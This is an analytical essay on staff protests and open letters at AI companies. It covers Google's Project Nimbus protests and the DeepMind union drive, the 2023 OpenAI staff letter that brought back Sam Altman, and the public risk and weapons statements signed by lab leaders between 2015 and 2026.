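In April 2021, Israel's finance ministry announced that Google and Amazon would supply cloud computing to the government, including its defence establishment, under a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus. Employees of both companies published a letter against it in The Guardian on 12 October. They withheld their names for fear of retaliation and said that more than 90 people at Google and more than 300 at Amazon had signed internally. They wanted both companies to leave the project and cut their ties with the Israeli military. The letter grew into a campaign, No Tech for Apartheid, with the support of outside groups such as Jewish Voice for Peace.

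Google kept the contract. It said Nimbus was for ordinary work by Israeli ministries, under its usual terms of service, and not for classified or military work related to weapons or intelligence. Some evidence counts against this. Before Google signed the contract, its lawyers worried that its services could facilitate human rights violations in the West Bank. In February 2024, the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate credited the Nimbus cloud with helping in battle.

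The contract reportedly forbids the companies from refusing service to particular parts of the Israeli government, including the army, or stopping work because of a boycott. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 disputes over AI systems and concluded that these terms made the staff protests ineffective, unlike those over Maven. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Google accepted the terms three years after its staff had revolted over a military contract, and a company can break a contract if it is willing to accept the consequences. Pi and colleagues also point to Google's business interests, and a single case cannot show whether those interests or the contract terms mattered more.

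Employees who openly opposed Nimbus risked their jobs. Google gave Ariel Koren, a marketing manager, 17 days to agree to move to São Paulo or lose her job. She called this retaliation and resigned in 2022, though the NLRB dismissed her complaint for lack of evidence. On 16 April 2024, dozens of employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, including the office of Thomas Kurian, the chief executive of Google Cloud. Nine faced trespassing charges. Google fired 28 people and later fired more, bringing the total to about 50 by the organisers' count. The campaign said some of them had not taken part, while Google said all had been directly involved.

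In June 2024, more than 1,100 students and young workers pledged not to take jobs at Google or Amazon while Project Nimbus continued. They were trying to pressure the companies from outside by withholding scarce talent, but Google did not withdraw from the project.

### DeepMind's letter and its union

A month after the sit-ins, about 200 people at Google DeepMind, roughly 5% of its staff, signed an internal letter to the company's leaders. The letter is dated 16 May 2024, and TIME made it public that August. The signatories asked DeepMind to investigate claims that militaries were using its technology through Google's cloud, to end any such access, and to set up a body to prevent military use in future. They argued that military work conflicted with Google's AI Principles. Google replied that it was complying with those principles, but staff told TIME they had received no meaningful response.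 In February 2025, Google removed the pledge on weapons from the principles.

After that, about 300 of DeepMind's London staff sought to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU). In May 2026, following Google's classified agreement with the Pentagon, 98% of the votes cast by CWU members at DeepMind favored seeking formal recognition (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Only members could vote, so the figure does not show the views of most of the roughly 1,000 staff the union would represent. The members wanted the old pledge restored, an independent ethics body, and a right for individuals to refuse projects on moral grounds.

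DeepMind rejected voluntary union recognition on 19 May but agreed to hold talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service (Communication Workers Union, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*, 2026). This gave the two sides 20 working days to negotiate, which they could extend, and postponed any legal process to force recognition (Muvija M, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026).

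The talks went badly. On 12 November the CWU and a second union, Unite, asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) quotes a CWU officer who accused managers of treating the matter as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". DeepMind said it had listened to supporters and opponents of the union and acted in good faith. Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026) reports that Google has also agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices, but only after a new law gave unions a right of access.

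The company could ignore a letter, but it would have to respect the result of a statutory ballot. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article in a newsletter that favours the union, reports that DeepMind argues staff may bargain over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts they work on. UK law largely supports this position, since it requires bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays unless the employer agrees to more. The union could therefore win its ballot and still have to persuade the company to meet its ethical demands.

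Sofia Liguori, a researcher who had supported the union, resigned over DeepMind's military contracts and published her employment agreement, which bars researchers for life from disparaging the company. DeepMind is now considering amending the clause, and Steinhorn attributes this to Liguori's campaign.

### Why the later letters achieved less

| Protest | Google staff taking part | What Google would have to give up | Two years later |
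| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dragonfly letters, August and November 2018 | Thousands, then at least 407 | A product it had not launched | Still not launched |
| Walkout, November 2018 | About 20,000, including contractors | A term in employment contracts | Forced arbitration still gone |
| Gebru letter, December 2020 | About 2,700 | A decision that managers had defended | Decision unchanged |
| Nimbus letter, October 2021 | More than 90 | A signed contract | Contract still running |
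| DeepMind letter, May 2024 | About 200 | Military customers | Weapons pledge withdrawn |

The job market can't explain the failure of the Nimbus letter, because technology companies were hiring rapidly when it appeared in October 2021, and Google's first mass layoffs came in January 2023. It doesn't explain the failure of the 2024 letter very well either, because DeepMind's researchers are among the hardest people in the industry to replace. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and worries about people leaving. Employees still often blame the job market, and current and former staff told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their position. Their worry about layoffs is real. In July 2026 union leaders gave Pichai a petition for layoff protections with 4,500 signatures, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff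 protections* (2026).

Google also made it harder to organise. Besides closing mailing lists, in late 2019 it cut back its all-staff meetings and introduced a calendar tool that tracked events with more than 100 participants. These limits probably reduced the number of signatures, but large petitions were still possible. About 2,700 people signed a letter supporting Gebru a year later, and the 2026 layoffs petition nearly matched the Maven letter's highest count, though from a workforce about twice the size. Letters against Nimbus may have attracted few signatures partly because employees disagreed about Israel or did not care enough to take a risk.

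Dismissals added to that risk. Google had fired several activists in November 2019, and two years later the Nimbus signatories stayed anonymous, which protected them but hid how senior they were. The 2024 dismissals came too late to explain why Google had kept the contract until then. They may have discouraged people at DeepMind from signing a month later, but 200 still signed. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) finds some evidence that large AI companies now do more military work with less resistance from their employees, which fits the falling numbers of signatories but does not explain them.

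The size of the contracts only partly explains which projects Google dropped. If Google and Amazon split Nimbus equally over its initial seven years, each would receive about $86 million a year. That is more than eight times what Google first earned from Maven, but less than the $125 million or more a year it may have hoped to earn from Maven later. Google also shelved a search engine for China that could have been worth much more than either contract.

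The successful letters differ from the failed ones mainly in how easily Google could do what they asked. It could let the Maven contract expire, leave Dragonfly unlaunched and delete a clause from its employment contracts. It would have had to break an agreement with a government to leave Nimbus, and overrule its own research executives to satisfy the Gebru letter. This is only a rough pattern because there are so few cases, and Google's attitude changed over the same years. By 2026 it was telling staff that it "proudly" worked with the US military, so the DeepMind signatories were asking for a restriction that their managers no longer believed in.

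One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff leverage had never been very direct and had always depended on "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough". Once Google has signed a long contract, stopping is expensive too, so staff have to make the cost of continuing much higher.

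## The OpenAI staff letter demanding that the board resign, November 2023

In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. Google's employees had never made such a damaging threat. Altman was back within five days. Few staff letters have won so much so quickly, but this one had unusual advantages. The signatories were defending their boss rather than opposing him, and they had the support of senior executives, most of the investors and Microsoft, a rich partner of OpenAI.

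### From dismissal to return

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, while the non-profit's board kept control. By November 2023 the board had six members. Three of them helped run the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University.

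On 16 November Sutskever and the three outsiders signed a document dismissing Altman and making Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. They told Altman by video call the next day, a Friday, and removed Brockman from the board. Brockman resigned from the company within hours.

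The only reason the board gave publicly for removing Altman was that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Early reports attributed the removal to a dispute over strategy. Fortune (2023), for example, repeated an account from anonymous sources that Altman and Sutskever had clashed over how fast to commercialise AI. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which came to trial in spring 2026, however, Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026).

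The directors had moved fast because they expected Altman to fight, but Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* found that they had not planned for their employees' disbelief. By Saturday the directors were discussing Altman's return. On Sunday he came to the office to negotiate, and Murati tried to rehire him. That night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employee who wanted to join them.

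The letter became public on Monday 20 November. Its signatories told the directors that the way they had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman had "undermined our mission and company", and that they were not competent to oversee OpenAI. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reprinted the threat and the demands. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft's new subsidiary. They also wrote, more firmly, that they would do so "imminently" unless all the directors resigned, the board appointed two new lead independent directors, and Altman and Brockman were reinstated. As possible directors, they suggested Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had recently left OpenAI's board.

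The number of signatures rose throughout the day. Fortune first reported more than 500 from a staff it put at 700, and the version seen by Silicon Republic had 599. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) reported at least 725 out of about 770. The highest well-sourced figure for that day is 747 out of 770, or 97%, in The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

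The directors were still holding out, and a person with direct knowledge of the talks said they were prepared to test whether employees would really quit. Late on Tuesday, the directors agreed to take Altman back.

### Staff, executives and a director

Murati's name came first on the letter. Part of the text also describes events from the executives' point of view, including meetings that most employees had not attended. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes passages in which the "leadership team" had suggested that the directors resign and had worked "around the clock" to find an agreement.

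Altman, whose reinstatement the letter sought, knew about it before the board received it. In texts that Field describes from the trial exhibits, he asked Murati, its first signatory, whether it was time to send it. Murati later told Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that Sutskever had signed "our petition". The letter was therefore not simply a spontaneous protest by employees, though these messages do not show that Altman wrote it or asked anyone to sign it.

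The letter had real support from ordinary staff. No breakdown of the 747 signatories by rank is available, but a company of 770 people has at most a few dozen executives, so the great majority must have been rank-and-file employees. Hundreds of employees had already campaigned online over the weekend with heart symbols and the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people". When the board appointed Shear, dozens announced that they were resigning.

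The executives had also tried to persuade the board without the staff's signatures, and failed. They told the directors in a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. The signatories quoted her remark as evidence against the board, and Sutskever confirmed it under oath in October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he thought she had put it even more directly. The directors appointed Shear despite the executives' warning. By Monday, almost every employee had signed a letter repeating it, and those employees had somewhere else to work.

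The testimony also seems to complicate the meaning of the two most prominent signatures, because both Sutskever and Murati had helped build the case for dismissing Altman. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and most of its screenshots came from Murati. Few colleagues who saw Murati's name at the top of the letter can have known about her role. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team about it. Toner thought Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind".

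Murati stood by her criticism of Altman. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports her testimony that he told different people opposite things. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field) reports from the courtroom that she also thought the board had followed a process nobody could trust, and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". She could consistently believe that Altman managed badly and that firing him in this way was worse, though her colleagues might have wanted to know that she held both views.

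Sutskever was still a director when he signed the letter demanding that every director resign. He said in court that he had believed OpenAI would not survive unless he backed Altman's return, according to Hemmadi (2026), in *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*. His public apology for his part in the dismissal had suggested a different reason, that he had changed his mind about Altman. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reported that he still thought executives without correct information could not achieve any grand goal, and that he blamed the board for rushing and taking poor legal advice. In his deposition, he corrected a Wall Street Journal report that he had expected employees to cheer the dismissal, saying he had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

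### Why the threat to leave was credible

A threat to quit works when employees would rather leave than stay if the employer refuses, and when their departure would hurt the employer more than giving in would. If they would rather stay, they will back down. Most threats by employees fail for this reason, because quitting means losing pay, shares and colleagues for an uncertain job elsewhere.

Microsoft's offer removed much of that uncertainty. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were positions for everyone at OpenAI. They could expect to keep the same colleagues and the same two leaders, at the company that already supplied OpenAI's computing hardware. Other employers were recruiting too. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries.

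The suspension of a planned share sale made staying at OpenAI less attractive. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was about to lead a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let many employees sell shares worth millions of dollars. Within hours of Altman's dismissal, the firm put the deal on hold and suggested that it would go ahead only if he returned.

As an invented example of how the share sale and Microsoft's offer worked together, suppose an engineer could get $2 million for her shares in the sale but would lose them by leaving, and that Microsoft would match her salary and add a joining bonus of $500,000. Before the dismissal, moving to Microsoft would have cost her $1.5 million, so a threat to leave would not have been credible. With the sale on hold, she might value her shares under the existing board at only $200,000, and moving would leave her $300,000 better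 off than staying. But she would still prefer Altman's return, which would restore the full $2 million. She therefore has a reason to sign the letter and, if the board refuses, to leave.

Her shares would also lose value with every colleague who left, so each new signature gave the remaining employees a stronger reason to leave. A threat to quit that would be a bluff from 20 people can therefore become believable from 700.

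Mass resignations would have badly damaged OpenAI. The resignations over Maven had hardly reduced Google's workforce, but OpenAI had only 770 people to train its models, keep ChatGPT running and serve its customers. It would have lost more than 190 of them if even a quarter had left. The Irish Times reported that Anthropic and Cohere, another AI developer, were already hearing from OpenAI customers who wanted an alternative. Shear could not have hired a replacement workforce in a week, whatever authority the board gave him.

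Investors added to the pressure. Some were exploring legal action to force the directors to reverse their decision, and Vinod Khosla, an early investor, called on Shear to quit. Thrive was trying to organise Altman's return. Microsoft had pledged up to $13 billion to OpenAI, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he would back Altman whether he worked at OpenAI or Microsoft. Even if the employees had stayed loyal to the board, OpenAI would have struggled to pay for its computers without these investors.

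Nobody knows how many of the 747 signatories would have left. Signing took a moment and did not commit them to leaving, since the wording was only that they "may choose to resign". Some of them did not want to work at Microsoft. But the threat could still work if the directors thought enough staff would leave to cripple the company, and the resignations announced on Sunday night suggested that some people were serious.

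### Legal authority and practical position

The directors had a legal right to stay. OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove a board member without notice or a formal meeting. Investors had no vote and, according to Fortune (2023), had been asked to accept that the founding charter "always comes first". Sutskever's change of sides made no legal difference, because the three outside directors could still outvote him.

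The directors' duty was also to OpenAI's mission rather than its survival. OpenAI describes that mission as developing AI that benefits all of humanity. Toner's remark sounded callous to the staff, but it followed from that duty. If OpenAI had become a danger to its own mission, a conscientious board might have had to let it fail. Murati believed the directors meant what they said. When Altman asked about sending the letter, she told him it "wouldn't matter", because they "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work).

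If she was right, a threat to destroy OpenAI should have failed. It probably worked because the staff could follow Altman to Microsoft. If they had scattered among a dozen companies, he would have lost his laboratory, but at Microsoft he would have run much the same one with no non-profit board above him. By holding out, the directors risked bringing about a worse version of what they had tried to prevent. Toner later described the choice as either undoing the dismissal or watching the company fall apart.

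Over the weekend, the board had also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever, who was on the call and opposed the idea, recalled that Toner was the most supportive and that the talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. A merger would have given OpenAI new leaders, but it probably would not have persuaded the existing staff to stay.

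### How freely people signed

Colleagues called and messaged some people who hesitated, imploring them to sign. Staff put growing pressure on Sutskever over the weekend, and Brockman's wife pleaded with him at the office to reconsider. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. She is not neutral, having lost her board seat in the dispute, but the fear would have been reasonable, because once Altman's return looked likely, nobody would want to be among the few who had not asked for it.

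The high count made this worse. With 747 of 770 employees signing, at most 23 names were missing, and anyone with the signatories' names and a staff directory could have identified them. Verified anonymous signatures can protect people who sign a letter against their employer, but not people who refuse to sign one in favour of their boss.

This kind of pressure cannot explain all the signatures. More than 500 people had signed by the time of the first press reports, when a non-signer was still one of many. The pressure more likely affected the last 100 or 200 people to sign. Many of the early signatories had money at stake, which is a different sort of influence, and many presumably just thought the board had behaved badly.

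Safety researchers may have been slower to sign. An OpenAI paper on using AI to explain the inner workings of neural networks had ten authors, nine of whom still worked at the company. According to one count, only five of the nine had signed when the total stood at about 700, or roughly 90% of staff. If each had decided independently and been as likely to sign as the average employee, the chance of five or fewer signing would have been less than 1%. But the nine worked closely together and probably discussed the letter, and whoever did the counting may have chosen the paper because names were missing. Some of the other four may also have signed later that day.

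Signing the letter did not necessarily mean having confidence in Altman. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who worked on preparing the world for very advanced AI, told the jury in Musk's case that she signed only because she feared that OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* quotes her as saying that his return seemed the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate". She, Murati and Sutskever all signed to save the company, and two of them had serious complaints about Altman. The 97% signing rate is therefore much better evidence of opposition to the board's course than of support for him.

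Little is publicly known about what happened to the people who did not sign. Some may have been on leave or asleep rather than refusing. Later departures are weak evidence of whether the company punished non-signers, because prominent signatories left too. Sutskever, Murati and Campbell had all gone by the end of 2024, a year in which OpenAI lost many of its safety staff.

### What the letter won

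| Demand | Result in November 2023 | Position by May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All directors resign | Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board; D'Angelo stayed | None of the three had returned |
| Two new lead independent directors, such as Taylor and Hurd | Taylor became chair and the economist Larry Summers joined; Hurd did not | Taylor still chair |
| Reinstate Altman | Chief executive again, without his board seat | Still chief executive; back on the board since March 2024 |
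| Reinstate Brockman | Back at the company, without his board seat | President |

Altman's return easily passes the two-year test for a lasting change. The signatories' main unmet demand was the resignation of the whole board. The departing directors also won a concession, an outside investigation of Altman's conduct. The law firm WilmerHale carried it out and concluded in March 2024 that his behaviour "did not mandate removal", but OpenAI did not publish a written report. The trial did not settle the question of his conduct either, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late.

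The staff had much less influence over who replaced the directors. Nadella testified that he and his Microsoft colleagues discussed 14 possible board members and vetoed at least two, although he described their input as suggestions. Altman texted Nadella a proposed board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive and Taylor in charge of the investigation. OpenAI adopted this arrangement. The signatories had also named Taylor, but investors had him on a list of candidates before the letter appeared.

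Credit for Altman's return is hard to divide because each group needed the others. The executives' warnings had failed on their own. If most employees had preferred to stay, Microsoft's offer would have brought it only two founders and a few friends, and without that offer the employees' threat to leave would have been much easier to doubt. The directors were discussing Altman's return on Saturday, two days before the letter, so they may already have been looking for a way to bring him back. Still, they hardened their position on Sunday night, when executives and investors already opposed them, and gave way about a day after nearly all the staff had signed.

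The employees used this bargaining power only to influence who ran OpenAI. They did not ask for a staff seat on the board, a say in appointments or any commitment on safety. They had no formal role when OpenAI later set out to change its legal structure, and by then Altman and most of the investors no longer needed their help against the board.

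## Public statements signed by lab executives, 2015 to 2026

Most of the statements that lab leaders signed from 2015 onwards asked other people to act or asked for nothing in particular, the main exception being a promise about weapons. Yet these leaders could have changed what their own companies did. Sam Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a public warning that AI might cause human extinction. This was six months before OpenAI's staff signed a letter to get Altman back.

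In January 2015, DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, signed a letter calling for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) by CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. That July, AI researchers called for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets "beyond meaningful human control", and Stop Killer Robots (2015) lists Hassabis among the notable signatories. He and Suleyman also signed a 2017 letter from company founders on the same subject, which Stop Killer Robots (2017) reproduced.

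In July 2018, the signatories of a public pledge promised to take no part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, and not to support anyone else who did. The Next Web (2018) named all three DeepMind founders among the signatories, and Common Dreams (2018) also named Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research. DeepMind itself was one of more than 160 organisations that signed, as Conn (2018) reported in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*.

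### Two letters in 2023

The weapons pledge came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the institute published a much more demanding letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not do so quickly. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May.

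Few of the signatories worked at a frontier AI company. The institute's list of prominent names includes three DeepMind research scientists, Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar, and Krakovna had also co-founded the institute. Nobody from OpenAI had signed by 30 March, according to Fortune (2023), and no leader of OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind ever did. The best-known technology executive on the list was Elon Musk, who had registered his own AI company, xAI, that month. A pause would have affected xAI very little, since it had no model close to GPT-4.

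Altman's name appeared on the list before publication, so he was apparently calling on his own company to stop. Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reported that the institute said the signature was fake and that it had removed it. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported that Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, denied having signed.

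On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a 22-word statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, according to the New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. This time the organisers checked signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which also noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

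### How the wording affected who signed

A chief executive who signed the March letter would have been asking his own company to stop its most important work and endorsing the view that decisions about such systems "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders" such as himself. Altman objected that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Anthropic avoided taking a position. A spokesperson told Fortune only that it was helpful for people to debate different approaches to safety (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*).

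The May statement did not specify who had to act or what they had to do. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said that a longer text could bury the main message and that "people might object to small details". Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, thought the lack of detail had attracted leaders such as Altman because it left their future options open. Both explanations are probably right.

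The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists at least 29 OpenAI employees as signatories, though some may have signed after the launch. About two dozen of these employees held no executive post, including the safety researchers Jan Leike and Rosie Campbell. The milder wording may have made it easier for them to sign, or they may have felt safer once their chief executive had signed. The three DeepMind researchers signed both letters, so at least some people were willing to sign without their boss.

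Sitting OpenAI directors also signed. Adam D'Angelo is listed as "board member, OpenAI", and Altman and Sutskever were on the board too. At least three of the six members of OpenAI's board that November had thus publicly agreed that AI could threaten human survival. They still disagreed about how to run the company, and D'Angelo and Sutskever joined in dismissing Altman less than six months after signing.

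### What governments did

The March letter did not bring about a pause, but it drew a response from legislators even though no lab leader had signed it. Within four weeks, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act called for a world summit on AI. They thought parts of the letter alarmist but shared its central concern. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), based on interviews with some of the early signatories, reports that many signatories had wanted this kind of attention.

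The British government changed its emphasis that spring. In March it had promised to avoid "heavy-handed legislation" on AI. On 7 June, eight days after the extinction statement, it announced an international summit on AI safety. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

The statement probably helped, but the same executives had already made their case in private. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, six days before the statement came out. When he responded to it, he mentioned that he had spoken to AI companies the week before. The public signatures may have mattered mainly by making it easier for politicians to talk about extinction without sounding foolish.

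The White House called in the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic on 4 May 2023. On 21 July it announced voluntary commitments by those four companies, Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection. They promised, among other things, to have outsiders help test models before release, to protect unreleased models from theft and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Meta joined although its leaders had not signed the extinction statement, so a company could make these promises without sharing the fear of extinction. Some of the promises described existing practice; for example, OpenAI had already had outsiders test GPT-4 before release.

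Binding rules have come more slowly. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, 2025) found that existing regulation dealt piecemeal with matters such as privacy and consumer safety and did not treat AI as an existential threat. Druzin, a law professor, had signed the extinction statement.

### What the companies did

No company paused because of the March letter, and The Decoder concluded that it had no effect on the industry's pace. But Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. OpenAI may have been doing roughly what the signatories wanted for part of the six-month pause they requested, though for its own reasons.

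The clearest change after the May statement was also at OpenAI. In July 2023, the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would study how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever and Leike, who had both signed the statement, led the team. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after both had resigned, so the promise does not meet the two-year test for a lasting change.

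Safety frameworks have lasted longer. These company policies set out which dangerous abilities to test for and what precautions to take if a model has them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Meta, whose leaders had not signed, published one only in February 2025. That order is consistent with the signatures showing which leaders were already worried about catastrophic risks. It is much weaker evidence that signing made them act, since they would probably have adopted such policies anyway.

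Signing also did not commit a leader to supporting any particular law. When the statement came out, Time noted that Altman had called for global regulation while pushing back against the EU's proposals.

The 2018 weapons pledge is a better test of whether an executive's signature binds a company, because the signatories promised something about their own conduct. According to Conn, however, it covered only weapons that can identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision. It did not cover drones under human control or systems that only defend against other weapons. Google's image analysis for Project Maven would also have fallen outside the pledge.

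Google has since sold cloud computing to the Israeli government and signed a classified AI agreement with the Pentagon. Neither deal clearly breaches the pledge. However, the signatories promised not to "support" the use of autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon agreement could become a breach if the military used Google's models to let such weapons choose their own human targets, and outsiders would be unlikely to find out.

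The pledge also added little to what Google had already promised. The company's AI Principles, published six weeks earlier, ruled out work on weapons in general, autonomous or not. When Google dropped that wider exclusion in 2025, Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining why. This did not break his pledge, because a person can support AI for national security and still oppose letting machines decide whom to kill.

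Hassabis also lacked control over some of the relevant decisions. He runs Google DeepMind, but Google's cloud business sells to military customers, and about 200 of his staff objected in their 2024 letter that this gave armed forces access to DeepMind's technology. Suleyman's promise was personal, so it no longer applied to DeepMind once he left, first for Inflection and then for Microsoft. DeepMind's signature as an organisation should outlast any founder, but its owner, Google, is not among the signatories Conn names. Nobody can enforce the pledge. An executive's signature can therefore restrain a company only while that executive stays, keeps the same view and controls the relevant decision.

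### A proposed ban and two company letters

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The signatories wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. The statement has collected 134,015 signatures on the institute's website. Supporters included the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry and Meghan.

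No chief executive of a frontier AI company signed the call for a ban on superintelligence. Altman had written earlier that year that OpenAI was turning towards superintelligence, and Meta had named its AI division after it. A leader could believe that AI might cause extinction and still reject a ban, perhaps because he expected a less careful rival to build it anyway. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, Fortune reported, but that letter asked only for the means to slow down if necessary.

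Companies have been more willing to sign in their own name when the text committed them to little. In March 2024 OpenAI, Salesforce, Hugging Face and dozens of others signed a letter started by the venture capitalist Ron Conway, accepting a "collective responsibility" to maximise AI's benefits and mitigate its risks. *OpenAI signs open letter to build AI responsibly* (Davalos, 2024) reports that the signatories named no specific actions for meeting that responsibility. Nobody could therefore have shown that OpenAI had broken the pledge. Altman said he was "excited for the spirit of this letter". Musk had sued OpenAI a few days earlier for allegedly putting profit ahead of humanity, so the company had a reason to announce good intentions at that time.

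The July 2026 letter in favour of open-weight models had a clearer political purpose. Willison saw it as an attempt to stop the US government from restricting such models on safety grounds. Microsoft led the letter, the signatories included Nvidia and Amazon, and OpenAI signed later. The companies argued that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. They also defended distillation, which means training one model on another's output.

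Anthropic did not sign. In a statement three days later, it said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but Amodei warned that powerful models could help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks. He also called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations".

Each company's position suited its business. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft and Amazon rent computers to people who use those models. Anthropic sells access to closed models and has the most to lose if competitors can copy them cheaply. That doesn't make any of their arguments wrong, but an official could have learned little from the signatures alone beyond each company's commercial interests.

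OpenAI backed both this letter and *Pacing the Frontier* within days. The two positions are compatible but in tension. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so any future slowdown would have to limit which models companies may release with open weights.

### Whose interests the statements serve

Critics had made a similar point about the 2023 letters. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suspected that the pause letter would benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate, because it exaggerated what their products could do. The linguist Emily Bender, who had written with Timnit Gebru about the risks of large language models, also thought it added to the hype. She saw the real harms as concentrated power, the reproduction of systems of oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and the environment.

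*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists several ways talk of extinction could help AI companies. It makes their technology sound powerful, which is good publicity and attracts investors. It gives executives a large role in policy, since they appear to be the only people who understand the danger. It may lead to rules that only established companies can afford. It also lets companies call for regulation of future systems while avoiding rules on the ones they already sell.

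Hendrycks answered the complaint about distraction by arguing that societies can manage several risks at once, and listed bias, misinformation and cyberattacks among the other urgent ones. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) answers the complaint about executives by pointing out that many signatories of the extinction statement were academics, politicians and philanthropists who did not share the executives' possible self-interest. It also argues that it is a mistake to blame talk of extinction for technology executives' influence, because they are prominent in policy debates for other reasons.

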